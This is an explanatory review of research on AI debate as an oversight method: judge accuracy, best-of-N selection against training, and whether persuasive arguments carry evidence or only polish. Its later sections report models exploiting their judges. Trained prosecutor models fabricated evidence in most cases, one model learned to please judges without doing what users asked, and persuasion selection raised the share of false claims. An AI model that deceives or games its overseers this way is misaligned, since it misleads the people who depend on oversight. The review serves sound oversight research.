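The finding is also limited to one dataset and to judges who couldn't see the story, because Khan and colleagues showed the relation between ratings and accuracy only on QuALITY. Before choosing that dataset, they tried debate on ten benchmarks with GPT-4 in every role and nothing hidden from the judge. Debate did worse than the best way of asking GPT-4 alone on every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

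Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked the paper but thought its original abstract overstated the findings. The abstract stated that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions", without mentioning QuALITY or that the advocates knew more than otherwise similar judges. Greenblatt objected that hiding a passage from the judge tests a narrow case, in which the judge is as clever as the advocates but less informed. Greenblatt also thought debate's failures elsewhere should change how people read this success, because the researchers had found a case where debate works well, which is weaker evidence than picking an interesting task in advance and finding that debate works there. In Greenblatt's view, a more natural test would give physics questions to a much weaker judge and compare its accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it solves the problems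 itself.

The researchers accepted the criticism of the abstract and revised it to name QuALITY and describe the judges as equally capable. They defended their choice of task, replying that models below GPT-4 had been too weak to judge debates, and that when GPT-4 filled every role, the transcript mostly added noise to questions the model could already answer. They had spent only a few weeks on the other tasks, so they didn't consider the failures there strong evidence against debate. Greenblatt largely agreed, and suspected that debate without hidden information was failing because the models weren't yet clever enough.

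Another reader objected that the title states as a general fact that debating with more persuasive models "leads to" more truthful answers, and suggested "led" instead. Greenblatt thought the title was acceptable. The reader had a point, because there was less support for the claim that accuracy in debate rises with persuasiveness than for the finding that debate beats consultancy.

The researchers named two results that would count against them. The first was debate failing with a GPT-4 judge and much stronger advocates, on tasks where the stronger model does far better alone. The second was the slope breaking down when advocates knew that their judge was a language model and tried strange adversarial strategies on it. The second result wouldn't have surprised them, but they would have attributed it to how easily such attacks fool current models and wouldn't have held it much against debate.

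They also wanted someone to test the slope on other datasets, even ones where debate doesn't beat the judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues did so later in 2024 and found a weaker rise, mostly on tasks with a hidden text. In 2026, experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues showed that debate can sometimes help without hidden information, but neither group rated its advocates' persuasiveness, so neither tested the slope.

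## Telling better evidence from rhetorical polish

Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates became more accurate as the advocates became more persuasive. If optimisation had added only polish, this would be hard to explain, because both sides used the same methods and could polish equally well. But the rise in accuracy doesn't show what changed in the arguments. Other checks involve examining the arguments directly, removing part of them, or giving them to a different judge.

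### What selection changed in the arguments

The simplest check is to count quotations, as Khan and colleagues did for self-play debates by some of their advocates. Stronger advocates used more and longer verified quotations, repeated quotations less often, and relied less on ones that matched the story loosely or not at all.

The count of long quotations doesn't alone establish that the evidence is better, although a long quotation is harder to take out of context than a short one. The preference model has instructions to trust only verified quotations, so it will tend to favour drafts that contain them, even if they are irrelevant to the question. Selection could therefore raise the count without improving the argument. The count also combines both sides of each debate, and a verified quotation can support the wrong answer, as the line about tourists did in the Tangier debate.

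A more informative statistic would be the share of quotations that actually support the answer being argued for, calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers. Someone who has read the story would have to mark the quotations, but a model could probably do most of the marking, since GPT-4-Turbo rarely gets these questions wrong when it can read the story.

### Removing the quotations or the prose

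Khan and colleagues also tested what each part of an argument contributes. They ran debates and consultancies in which the advocates could use only quotes, only their own words, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both the advocate (with best-of-16) and the judge.

Under both protocols, accuracy fell when the advocates couldn't quote, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and prose together, so on balance the advocates' own words helped the wrong side. In the Tangier debate, the quotation was genuine, but the advocate misidentified who had spoken it.

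Banning prose would also ban rebuttals like the other advocate's objection that the line belonged to the narrator. Khan and colleagues kept both prose and quotations in their main experiments because people find such arguments more natural to read and because they are closer to how language models are really used. Even so, 81% of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form said they mostly used quotations to decide.

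This experiment shows that quotations help judges and prose tends to hurt them at one level of optimisation, but it doesn't show whether best-of-N improves the quotations or the prose. To find out, an experimenter could delete everything except the verified quotations from debates between single-draft advocates and debates between best-of-16 advocates, then have a judge decide from what remains. If accuracy were still higher for the best-of-16 debates, selection must have found better quotations, whereas if the difference disappeared, it had come from the prose.

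One can also add content instead of removing it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had model advocates argue legal cases before model judges. Some advocates received a summary of the arguments from the original case, while others had to think of their own. The advocates with the original arguments won more often in all eight head-to-head trials, which covered two advocate models and four judges. With the judges pooled, the advantage was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.1, perhaps because the newer model could already think of most of those arguments. These judges were therefore responding at least partly to substance.

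### Length, order and tone

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of length in a six-player tournament. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged 291 questions. Ratings rose with length, so the researchers imposed strict word limits.

Some of the rise may have been deserved, because a 300-word argument has room for more evidence. Word limits make comparisons between advocates fairer, but they don't show how much of the preference for length was a mistake. Varying the length while keeping the quotations the same would measure that.

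People's accuracy seems less sensitive to argument length. One early human trial compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350, and accuracy in debate stayed within the same narrow range as in the other trials with GPT-4 advocates. In the feedback form, 56% of judges had said longer arguments were easier to judge.

Extra rounds also add words. When Khan and colleagues let debates run for up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate throughout, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. The researchers suspect that later rounds help the wrong side, and that an advocate better at finding quotations for the right answer would reduce the loss of accuracy. This is plausible because an advocate can keep talking after it runs out of good quotations.

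GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge most prone to favouring an answer because of its position. When there was a transcript to read, GPT-4-Turbo showed about as much of this bias as people did, though it sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped and was more than 98% confident both times.

Swapping the answers corrects for this bias, but the effect of speaking order is harder to correct. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. In one version, the second advocate could read its opponent's latest argument before replying, and it won far more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. It might have won by making better rebuttals or just by having the last word. Swapping the arguments afterwards can't settle which, because the replies would no longer make sense. Having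 the advocates argue simultaneously avoids the problem.

Tone is a limited guide to whether an argument will mislead a model judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording swayed all 14 models tested, which often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions of maths problems. But in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), the amount of rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how far it misled the judges. An experimenter who searches arguments for flattery and emotional appeals will therefore miss those that mislead in a neutral tone.

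### A different audience

Without retraining the judge, an experimenter can show the same arguments to other judges, and much of best-of-N's gain remained with those judges. This check is less informative when the judges are similar. Models from different companies may share biases, such as favoring long arguments, and a trick that exploits a shared bias will work on all of them. Khan and colleagues looked for one obvious bias, a preference for advocates built on the judge's own base model, and saw no clear sign of it in their tournament.

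People are a more distant audience than model judges, and they responded in almost the same way to the two weaker advocates, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Claude 2.1's rating was 139 points higher, which implies that it should win 69% of their debates before model judges. The gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo was only 62 points, yet those two clearly differed in how well they persuaded people.

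If those results are right, much of what model judges rewarded in Claude 2.1 made no difference to people. It could have been polish that appeals only to models or a real improvement that people overlooked, so disagreement between audiences doesn't by itself show which one is mistaken.

The comparison is also rough. The human trial of the two weaker advocates was so small that chance could easily have affected the result. The ratings came from debates between different advocates, while people's responses came from consultancies and self-play. Having people judge debates between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo would test more directly whether they see the 139-point gap.

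### What a more capable advocate would add

Human judges' mistakes show what the optimised advocates still lacked. In the main human trial, judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, for a total of 161 mistakes in 953 judgements. Khan and colleagues recorded one or more causes for each mistake, and the most common are listed below.

| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
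|---|---|---|
| The advocate for the right answer chose its quotations badly | 67% | 13% |
| The advocate for the right answer didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The right answer needed large inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of the consultant | – | 74% |
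| The judge believed a consultant that had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

The most useful figure here is that the advocate for the right answer quoted badly in 67% of the debates it lost, even though it was already using best-of-16. Often it left out a quotation from the story that clearly proved its answer or disproved something the opponent had said. It also often repeated a quotation instead of finding a new one.

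A more capable advocate would presumably read the story better and find more of those quotations. If that corrected every mistake in the 67%, accuracy in debate would rise from 88% to about 96%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of the mistakes had more than one cause and a more capable opponent would also find better quotations for the wrong answer. Still, the missing skill is mostly finding evidence, and selecting among drafts can't add evidence that none of them contains.

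However, this analysis can't show how often polish won a debate. Its categories attribute wrong verdicts to the judge, the advocate for the right answer, or the question, and none covers an advocate for the wrong answer arguing unusually well. The nearest category covers judges who believed a consultant with no plausible evidence, and accounts for 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, or about 3% of all consultancies.

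Khan and colleagues also examined only the wrong verdicts. Advocates for the right answer may have quoted just as badly in many debates they won. If so, bad quotations explain less than the 67% suggests. Marking a sample of the correct verdicts in the same way would show whether this happened.

### Selection and scale in political persuasion

The largest test of selection on people comes from outside the debate literature. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how selection and model size each affect people's opinions, and checked whether the models' claims were true.

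The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for up to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

To select replies, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N with a scoring model that was trained on real changes of opinion, whereas Khan and colleagues prompted theirs to act as the judge would.

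Selection increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, using ten times more computing power in the original training added 1.83 points. At that rate, matching the gain from selection would take about 18 times the computing power, because 2.32 divided by 1.83 is 1.27 factors of ten.

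The gain was much smaller for proprietary models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, at 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.59 points, so selection helped these models only as much as about 2.5 times the computing power would. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the selector with less to choose from. This may also explain why increasing N helped GPT-4-Turbo little in the debate tournament.

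At least among the open models, selection looks like a fair substitute for a larger model in how persuasive the arguments are, but not in how true their claims are.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Ten times the computing power, open models | +1.83 | Rose with scale |
| Training open models on the most persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
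| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selection and greater scale both made the open models more persuasive, but selection made them less accurate and scale made them more accurate. An advocate strengthened by selection could therefore be as persuasive as a larger model while a smaller share of what it says is true. This is a direct reason to doubt that persuasiveness added by selection resembles persuasiveness that comes with capability.

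But a new commercial model differs from the last one in more than scale. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between them to later training. GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-3.5 but made inaccurate claims about 13 percentage points more often. So the result for scale doesn't guarantee that the next model released will be both more persuasive and more truthful.

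Telling the models to supply facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use stories or appeals to the listener's moral values. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and selection increased the number of claims the open models made. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would persuade most, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about sixteen accurate ones instead of five.

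The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. It seems more likely that people responded to the amount of information and couldn't tell which parts were true. In a debate, an argument full of genuine but irrelevant quotations can impress a judge in the same way.

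The political experiments are much closer to consultancy than to debate. Nobody was there to challenge a false statistic, and no tool marked claims as verified. If an opponent had exposed false claims, they would have weakened the model's case, and a selector trained on such exchanges might have learned to avoid them. The fall in the accuracy of the model's claims is therefore a stronger reason to worry about one-sided advice than about debate. The experiments can't show whether selection led people to worse verdicts, because most of the political positions had no right answer.

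*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaders instructed to supply information outperformed expert human persuaders, but again in conversations where nobody argued the other side.

### When persuasiveness and rated quality disagree

Polish can raise an advocate's win rate. Asking a separate model to rate the quality of the arguments is not a simple solution, as the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues show.

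The researchers first measured what four models believed by asking each one 300 opinion questions several times. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, even when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, each arguing both for and against its own view, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed.

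The researchers then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to choose the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So the models won more often with the arguments that GPT-5 tended to judge worse.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as research on human lying has found. They add that it's unclear whether this applies to language models.

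A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with the advocates before the debate began. It saw each question in 24 trials with simultaneous arguments. On average, it chose the same side in 84.5% of them, regardless of who was arguing. Many of the questions were fairly clear-cut, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If the judge shared most of the advocates' views, an advocate defending its own view would usually have the easier side. It could then win with a plainer argument, while its opponent would need a more elaborate one and still lose.

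Haiku also judged whole debates, including the replies, whereas GPT-5 compared single arguments. The difference in judges or in material could each account for part of the disagreement between the two measurements. Using one model for both tasks, on stories it hasn't read, would remove most of the influence of its prior opinions. Questions about the stories would also have known answers, unlike questions of opinion, so the experimenter could see whether the win rate or the quality rating matched the truth more often.

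## Training the judge to discount polish

A different judge may share the first one's mistakes, so another check is to train those mistakes out of the judge and see how much of the advocate's lead remains. An experimenter would fine-tune the judge to pick the right answer in debates by optimised advocates on questions with known answers, then measure the advocates again on new questions. The lead came from better arguments if it remains and optimisation also makes the retrained judge more accurate, and from polish if it disappears.

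Nobody seems to have run this test in full. Several experiments cover parts of it, and they suggest the result would be harder to interpret than this simple version implies.

### Three ways to lose a lead

In a hypothetical example, a best-of-16 advocate might win 60% of its debates against a single-draft version of itself after the judge is retrained.

| Outcome | Judge's accuracy when the optimised advocate defends the right answer | When it defends the wrong answer | Optimised advocate's win rate | Judge's overall accuracy |
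|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| The judge stops rewarding polish | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| The judge ignores the arguments | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| The judge becomes nearly perfect | 98% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| The lead survives | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

The lead disappears in three of the four outcomes, but it may not have come from polish in all three. Every advocate also wins half its debates if the judge ignores the arguments, or if the judge can find the answer from the weaker advocate's evidence.

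To find out whether the retrained judge is ignoring the arguments, the experimenter can train a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. If the retrained judge is no more accurate than the blind one, it isn't using what the advocates wrote. If optimisation improved the evidence, the retrained judge should be more accurate in self-play debates between two optimised copies than in those between two plain copies. If the judge is nearly perfect with both, the experiment needs harder questions or a weaker judge.

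Retraining could also teach the judge to recognise which advocate was told to defend the wrong answer. Such advocates sometimes concede, and a judge trained on the right answers would learn to look for concessions. Its accuracy would then rise even if it weighed evidence no better than before, so the experimenter should remove debates containing concessions before retraining.

### Teaching judges with known answers

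Khan and colleagues tried to improve their judges as well as their advocates by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates. Training the model to reply with only the letter of the right answer raised its accuracy to about that of Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy. Khan and colleagues suspect that deliberation is difficult for language models and that imitating people's reasoning keeps them from learning it efficiently.

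Putting two to four example debates in the prompt, with the correct answers, raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. Adding more examples didn't help further and sometimes lowered accuracy, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse with any number of examples. The researchers also tried using only debates that human judges had got wrong, which might have taught the model to recognize misleading arguments. With up to four examples, these worked no better than random debates, and with more than four, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy started to fall.

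All these examples came from human debaters, so a judge couldn't learn from them the patterns particular to best-of-16 arguments. Khan and colleagues also didn't rate the advocates again with the improved judges. Their results show that the judges could be improved, but not whether polish had been misleading them.

Fine-tuning has mostly helped in later work too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most fine-tuned judges were more robust than the models they were built on. One got worse, which the paper attributes to biases in its training data. Training on human preferences could teach a judge to reward polish if the people labeling the examples are swayed by it, a problem that labels from an answer key avoid.

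### Why voting doesn't remove polish

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes were enough to raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, which cut errors by 19%. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

A short calculation suggests why. If the judge picks the right answer with probability r each time it reads a transcript, and its votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

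3r² − 2r³.

The majority is right 78% of the time when r is 70%, but only 35% of the time when r is 40%. Voting therefore moves each verdict towards the answer the judge already tends to give, which removes occasional slips but makes consistent mistakes more certain. A judge that usually believes a dishonest consultant will believe it more often after a vote. Khan and colleagues instead interpret the consultancy result as more evidence that consultancy gets worse as the judge gets stronger.

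If polish misleads a judge every time, polling that judge repeatedly won't correct the mistake. Different judges might help if they make different mistakes. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. None of the methods they tried for combining model judges produced a significant gain, even with more judges.

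They also let panels of model judges discuss the debate. When every judge on a panel was the same model, outnumbered judges abandoned a correct view more often than a wrong one, even when the judges with the correct view had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models, which is some reason to choose judges that differ.

### A GPT-3.5 judge trained on GPT-4o debates

The experiment closest to the retrained-judge test is in a 2024 post, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, and it tested judging across a capability gap. It used MMLU-Pro, a set of roughly high-school-level questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong options, and two copies of GPT-4o debated for three turns, one arguing for that option and the other for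 the right answer.

The researchers fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labeled with the right answers, and trained a blind judge on the same questions without the debates. They then tested both kinds of judge on 1,000 new questions, and had every debate judged twice, with the order of the advocates swapped the second time.

| What the judge sees | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
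| No debate | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o debates | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| GPT-4o debates, best-of-4 | 75.2% | 79.75% |

Training the judge seems to have been essential. With an untrained GPT-3.5 judge, none of the advocates raised accuracy above the blind judge's. After training, accuracy also rose with the advocates' Elo ratings across different base models.

Oddly, best-of-4 raised the GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy by about two points but didn't significantly raise the advocate's rating. Training the judge to discount polish probably doesn't explain this. The ratings came from a judge trained on best-of-4 debates, but the post's author says that they were about the same with an untrained judge. One possible explanation is a mismatch between GPT-4o, which chose the best drafts, and the much weaker judge.

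The gain in accuracy is uncertain too. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. Using the same questions in both conditions should make the comparison somewhat more precise, though. For the GPT-4o mini judge, best-of-4 added only half a point.

A commenter on the post also objected that the judge, having trained on GPT-4o debates, might do worse with GPT-3.5 advocates just because their arguments were unfamiliar. Accuracy would then rise with the advocate's strength even if stronger advocates were no more helpful. The author replied that training a separate judge for each advocate would give roughly the same graph. Using separate judges would also make the full test fairer, with one trained on plain debates, another on optimised ones, and each tested on both kinds.

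Training judges on debates by advocates of mixed ability does not easily solve the problem. When the researchers did this with advocates ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the results were negative, presumably because the judges learned to ignore the debates. A blind judge is needed to detect when this happens.

Two other projects trained their judges and examined how accuracy changed with the advocates' strength. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained a judge alongside its advocates and found no strong relation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a judge that was trained and calibrated, so that its confidence matched how often it was right. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that accuracy still rose with the advocates' strength in debate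 but did not rise significantly in any other protocol.

Michael trained the judge because Khan and colleagues' judge had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that does so can't be more than 60% accurate in consultancy, whatever the consultant writes. Such a judge would make almost any consultant look dangerous, so consultancy's poor results in 2024 may have been partly due to the judge.

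### Resisting persuasion and accepting it

A judge that refuses to be persuaded of anything won't be swayed by polish, but it can't benefit from debate either. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to recognise when to accept persuasion and when to resist it. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, branching each conversation into several possible replies. A reply scored a point if it gave the right answer, plus a point for every right answer later in its branch. They then trained the models to favour higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should hold its ground and cases where it should give way.

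They compared this balanced training with training only to resist and training only to accept. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B, including a test in which they simply asked the model whether it was sure.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right before "Are you sure?" | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
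| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist adopted the least misinformation and almost never changed its answer when challenged, but its initial answers were much worse, though this varied greatly between training runs. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

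This is encouraging for judge training, but the balanced models decided mainly by comparing the prior plausibility of the two answers. Although that works for trivia, a judge of QuALITY debates has no such prior, so it would have to learn to compare the evidence instead.

*ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific questions. It rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer after criticism and penalises it for abandoning a right one. This training made models with 4 and 9 billion parameters more accurate after criticism on three sets of questions. As with the trivia, it requires questions whose right answers are known.

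Other ways of making a judge harder to persuade don't necessarily make it better at telling good arguments from bad ones. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models resisted persuasion much more when they reasoned before answering, but that doesn't show that the arguments they rejected were bad. Some of the instructions tested in *Can You Trick the Grader?* reduced the effect of persuasive language on model judges, but the remaining effect was substantial.

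Training against a stubborn judge can make the arguments less honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and persuade a model juror to convict. The neutral juror began with a 50% belief in guilt and the stubborn juror with 10%. By the end of training, prosecutors fabricated evidence in 73% of cases when facing the neutral juror and in nearly all cases when facing the stubborn one. The stubborn juror's belief in guilt still rose by 86 percentage points on average, to about 96%.

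This setup had no defence advocate, so it was closer to consultancy than to debate. Even so, a judge that demands more persuasion without checking evidence gives advocates a reason to invent it.

### Can training keep up with a judge's mistakes?

One view is that judge exploitation is a temporary problem, because developers can remove each weakness advocates find by adding examples of it to the judge's training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports this view. It trained reward models on inputs designed to fool them, and they became harder to exploit. Language models trained against these reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a separate model judge preferred their answers.

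The opposing view is that enough optimisation will find mistakes in any fixed judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models easily learn, through training, to fool model judges of mathematics that have had no special preparation. The answers that did so were ordinary wrong solutions, so filtering out strange-looking text wouldn't have helped. People have lasting weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges show hindsight bias, make statistical errors and stay too close to the first figure they hear.

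Better judges have the same problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model's scores, then used them to train other models. When the judges scored without reasoning first, they eventually gave the trained models almost perfect scores, while the larger model's ratings of those models fell. When the judges reasoned first, the larger model's ratings rose too, but reading the outputs showed that one of the trained models had learned to please judges without doing what users asked. A different judge, on a public benchmark, also rated that model's outputs highly.

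On ordinary answers, both kinds of small judge had agreed with the larger model about equally well, so a standard test would have given little warning. The result also weakens the case for checking arguments with an unrelated judge, since approval from several judges can still come from exploitation. Liu and colleagues call for more robust judges but don't test whether retraining would have fixed these judges.

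The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for the second comes mostly from judges that stayed fixed during long training runs. Best-of-16 applies much less pressure, and a judge retrained once might well withstand it. An experimenter can check by running best-of-N again with the retrained judge as the preference model. If the advocate's win rate rises and accuracy in self-play falls, the selected arguments are exploiting new mistakes by the judge. Repeating the cycle would show whether each round exposes fewer new mistakes, as the optimistic view predicts.

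Each round of retraining the judge requires questions with known answers, which are unavailable where oversight is needed. Retraining therefore gives up an advantage of win rates, which need no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out that developers who had the right answers would train on them directly instead of relying on a judge. They doubt that continually updating the judge will keep working as models improve, and think debate has a better chance because the stronger model helps the judge.

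A judge trained on questions with known answers might still be useful on questions without them, if what it learns carries over. Radhakrishnan proposes training a judge on a range of tasks with known answers, then freezing it and testing it with advocates on a new task. The experimenter would use the new task's answer key only to measure accuracy. The retrained-judge test could use the same design, for example by training the judge on debates about science fiction and testing it on debates about science articles. The improvement should carry over if the judge learned to check whether a quotation supports the claim made about it. A judge that learned only that certain phrases tend to accompany wrong answers about stories would probably do no better on the articles than an untrained one.

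## Does inference-time optimisation predict what training does?

In a 2024 online discussion of the paper, one reader was surprised that Khan and colleagues hadn't trained any advocate against the judge. The reader had taken "more persuasive" to mean something like a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to fool another by following its gradient, which shows what small changes would fool it more. Without such training, the reader expected the result to generalise much less far. One author disagreed and called best-of-N a very good approximation of reinforcement learning (RL). Valentine, another author, thought best-of-N with the judge as preference model was a reasonable stand-in for moderate amounts of RL, but that real training would apply much more pressure and spread the advocates over a wider range of Elo ratings.

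The disagreement came partly from confusing the judge's gradient with the gradient used to update the advocate. RL needs only the judge's scores, which it uses to change the advocate's weights so that high-scoring arguments become more likely. It can therefore work with human judges, and the reader accepted that doing without the judge's gradient suits experiments meant to imitate them. Best-of-N also needs only the judge's scores, but it uses them to select an argument and leaves the advocate's weights unchanged.

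### Picking an argument and learning to write it

Suppose one in a thousand of an advocate's arguments contains a trick that always wins over the judge. With best-of-16, the trick appears in 1.6% of the chosen arguments, because that is how often at least one of the 16 drafts contains it. Best-of-N selection can multiply the frequency of a rare argument by at most N.

Now suppose that each round of training only chooses the better of two drafts, but the model then learns to write like the winners and starts the next round from there. The trick appears in 1.6% of arguments after four rounds, the same as with best-of-16. It appears in 64% after ten rounds and 98% after twelve. An experimenter would need 1,024 drafts per argument to match ten rounds by selection alone.

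Real training is messier, but the example shows how small steps compound. If a trick works on many questions, each success in training also makes the model more likely to use it on all of them, whereas best-of-N starts afresh with each question. And training can gradually lead a model to arguments that the original would almost never have written.

### Training on stories the judge can't read

The earliest of these experiments used best-of-N as a low-compute test before training. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes choosing arguments by how confident they made the judge, as an approximation of what RL would reward. RL was to go ahead only if the advocates argued sensibly for both answers, their Elo ratings rose steadily with N, and the judge did better with the debate than without it. The results met these conditions closely enough for training to go ahead.

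The advocates and the judge were versions of Claude 2. Each advocate wrote one opening argument about a QuALITY story without seeing its opponent's. An argument's reward was the judge's score for the advocate's answer minus its score for the other answer. Radhakrishnan trained the advocates on 1,586 questions and kept 500 for testing. Ratings rose with training and with N, the number of drafts to select from. Selecting among a trained advocate's drafts made it more persuasive than training alone did.

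In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman summarised the results as a gain of about 100 Elo points for the advocates and a rise in judge accuracy from 73% to 78%. Radhakrishnan was also training the judge, so these figures don't show that stronger advocates made it more accurate. The accuracies were 73.1%, 74.7% and 77.7% after 0, 25 and 50 steps of the judge's training, each averaged over all the advocates. A blind judge trained on the same questions stayed at about 67%, so the real judge had learned to use the arguments better. With the judge held fixed, accuracy was not strongly related to the advocates' ratings. Best-of-N had correctly predicted that training would make the advocates more persuasive, but the experiment gave little evidence that their greater persuasiveness helped the judge.

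Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of NYU's Alignment Research Group then combined selection and training in a preliminary study. They ran four models at four values of N each, making 16 advocates. One of the models had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of a model's arguments and makes the better argument in each pair more likely. For best-of-N, they replaced Khan and colleagues' dummy line with two simulated speeches for the opposing side, so that the judge compared each draft with an actual argument.

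Accuracy rose with the advocates' strength, as it had for Khan and colleagues. But it rose almost identically in what the NYU group calls double consultancy, where the judge reads two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer. The consultants had learned to persuade a judge who saw only one argument. In a one-round debate neither advocate can reply to the other, so the judge sees the same format under both protocols. The rise therefore didn't depend on the advocates competing with each other, and reading a stronger case for both answers seems to have been enough.

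The final paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, switched to two-round debates. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then trained it with a modified DPO. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the program continued the debate from each to estimate how confident the judge would be in that side at the end. Ordinary DPO uses only which speech did better, but the modified version also uses how much better it did.

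On 433 test questions, the advocate's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't change. Averaged over all stages of training, accuracy was 68% in ordinary consultancy, 75% in double consultancy and 77% in debate. One-round debates were as accurate as two-round debates, so rebuttal still seemed to contribute little.

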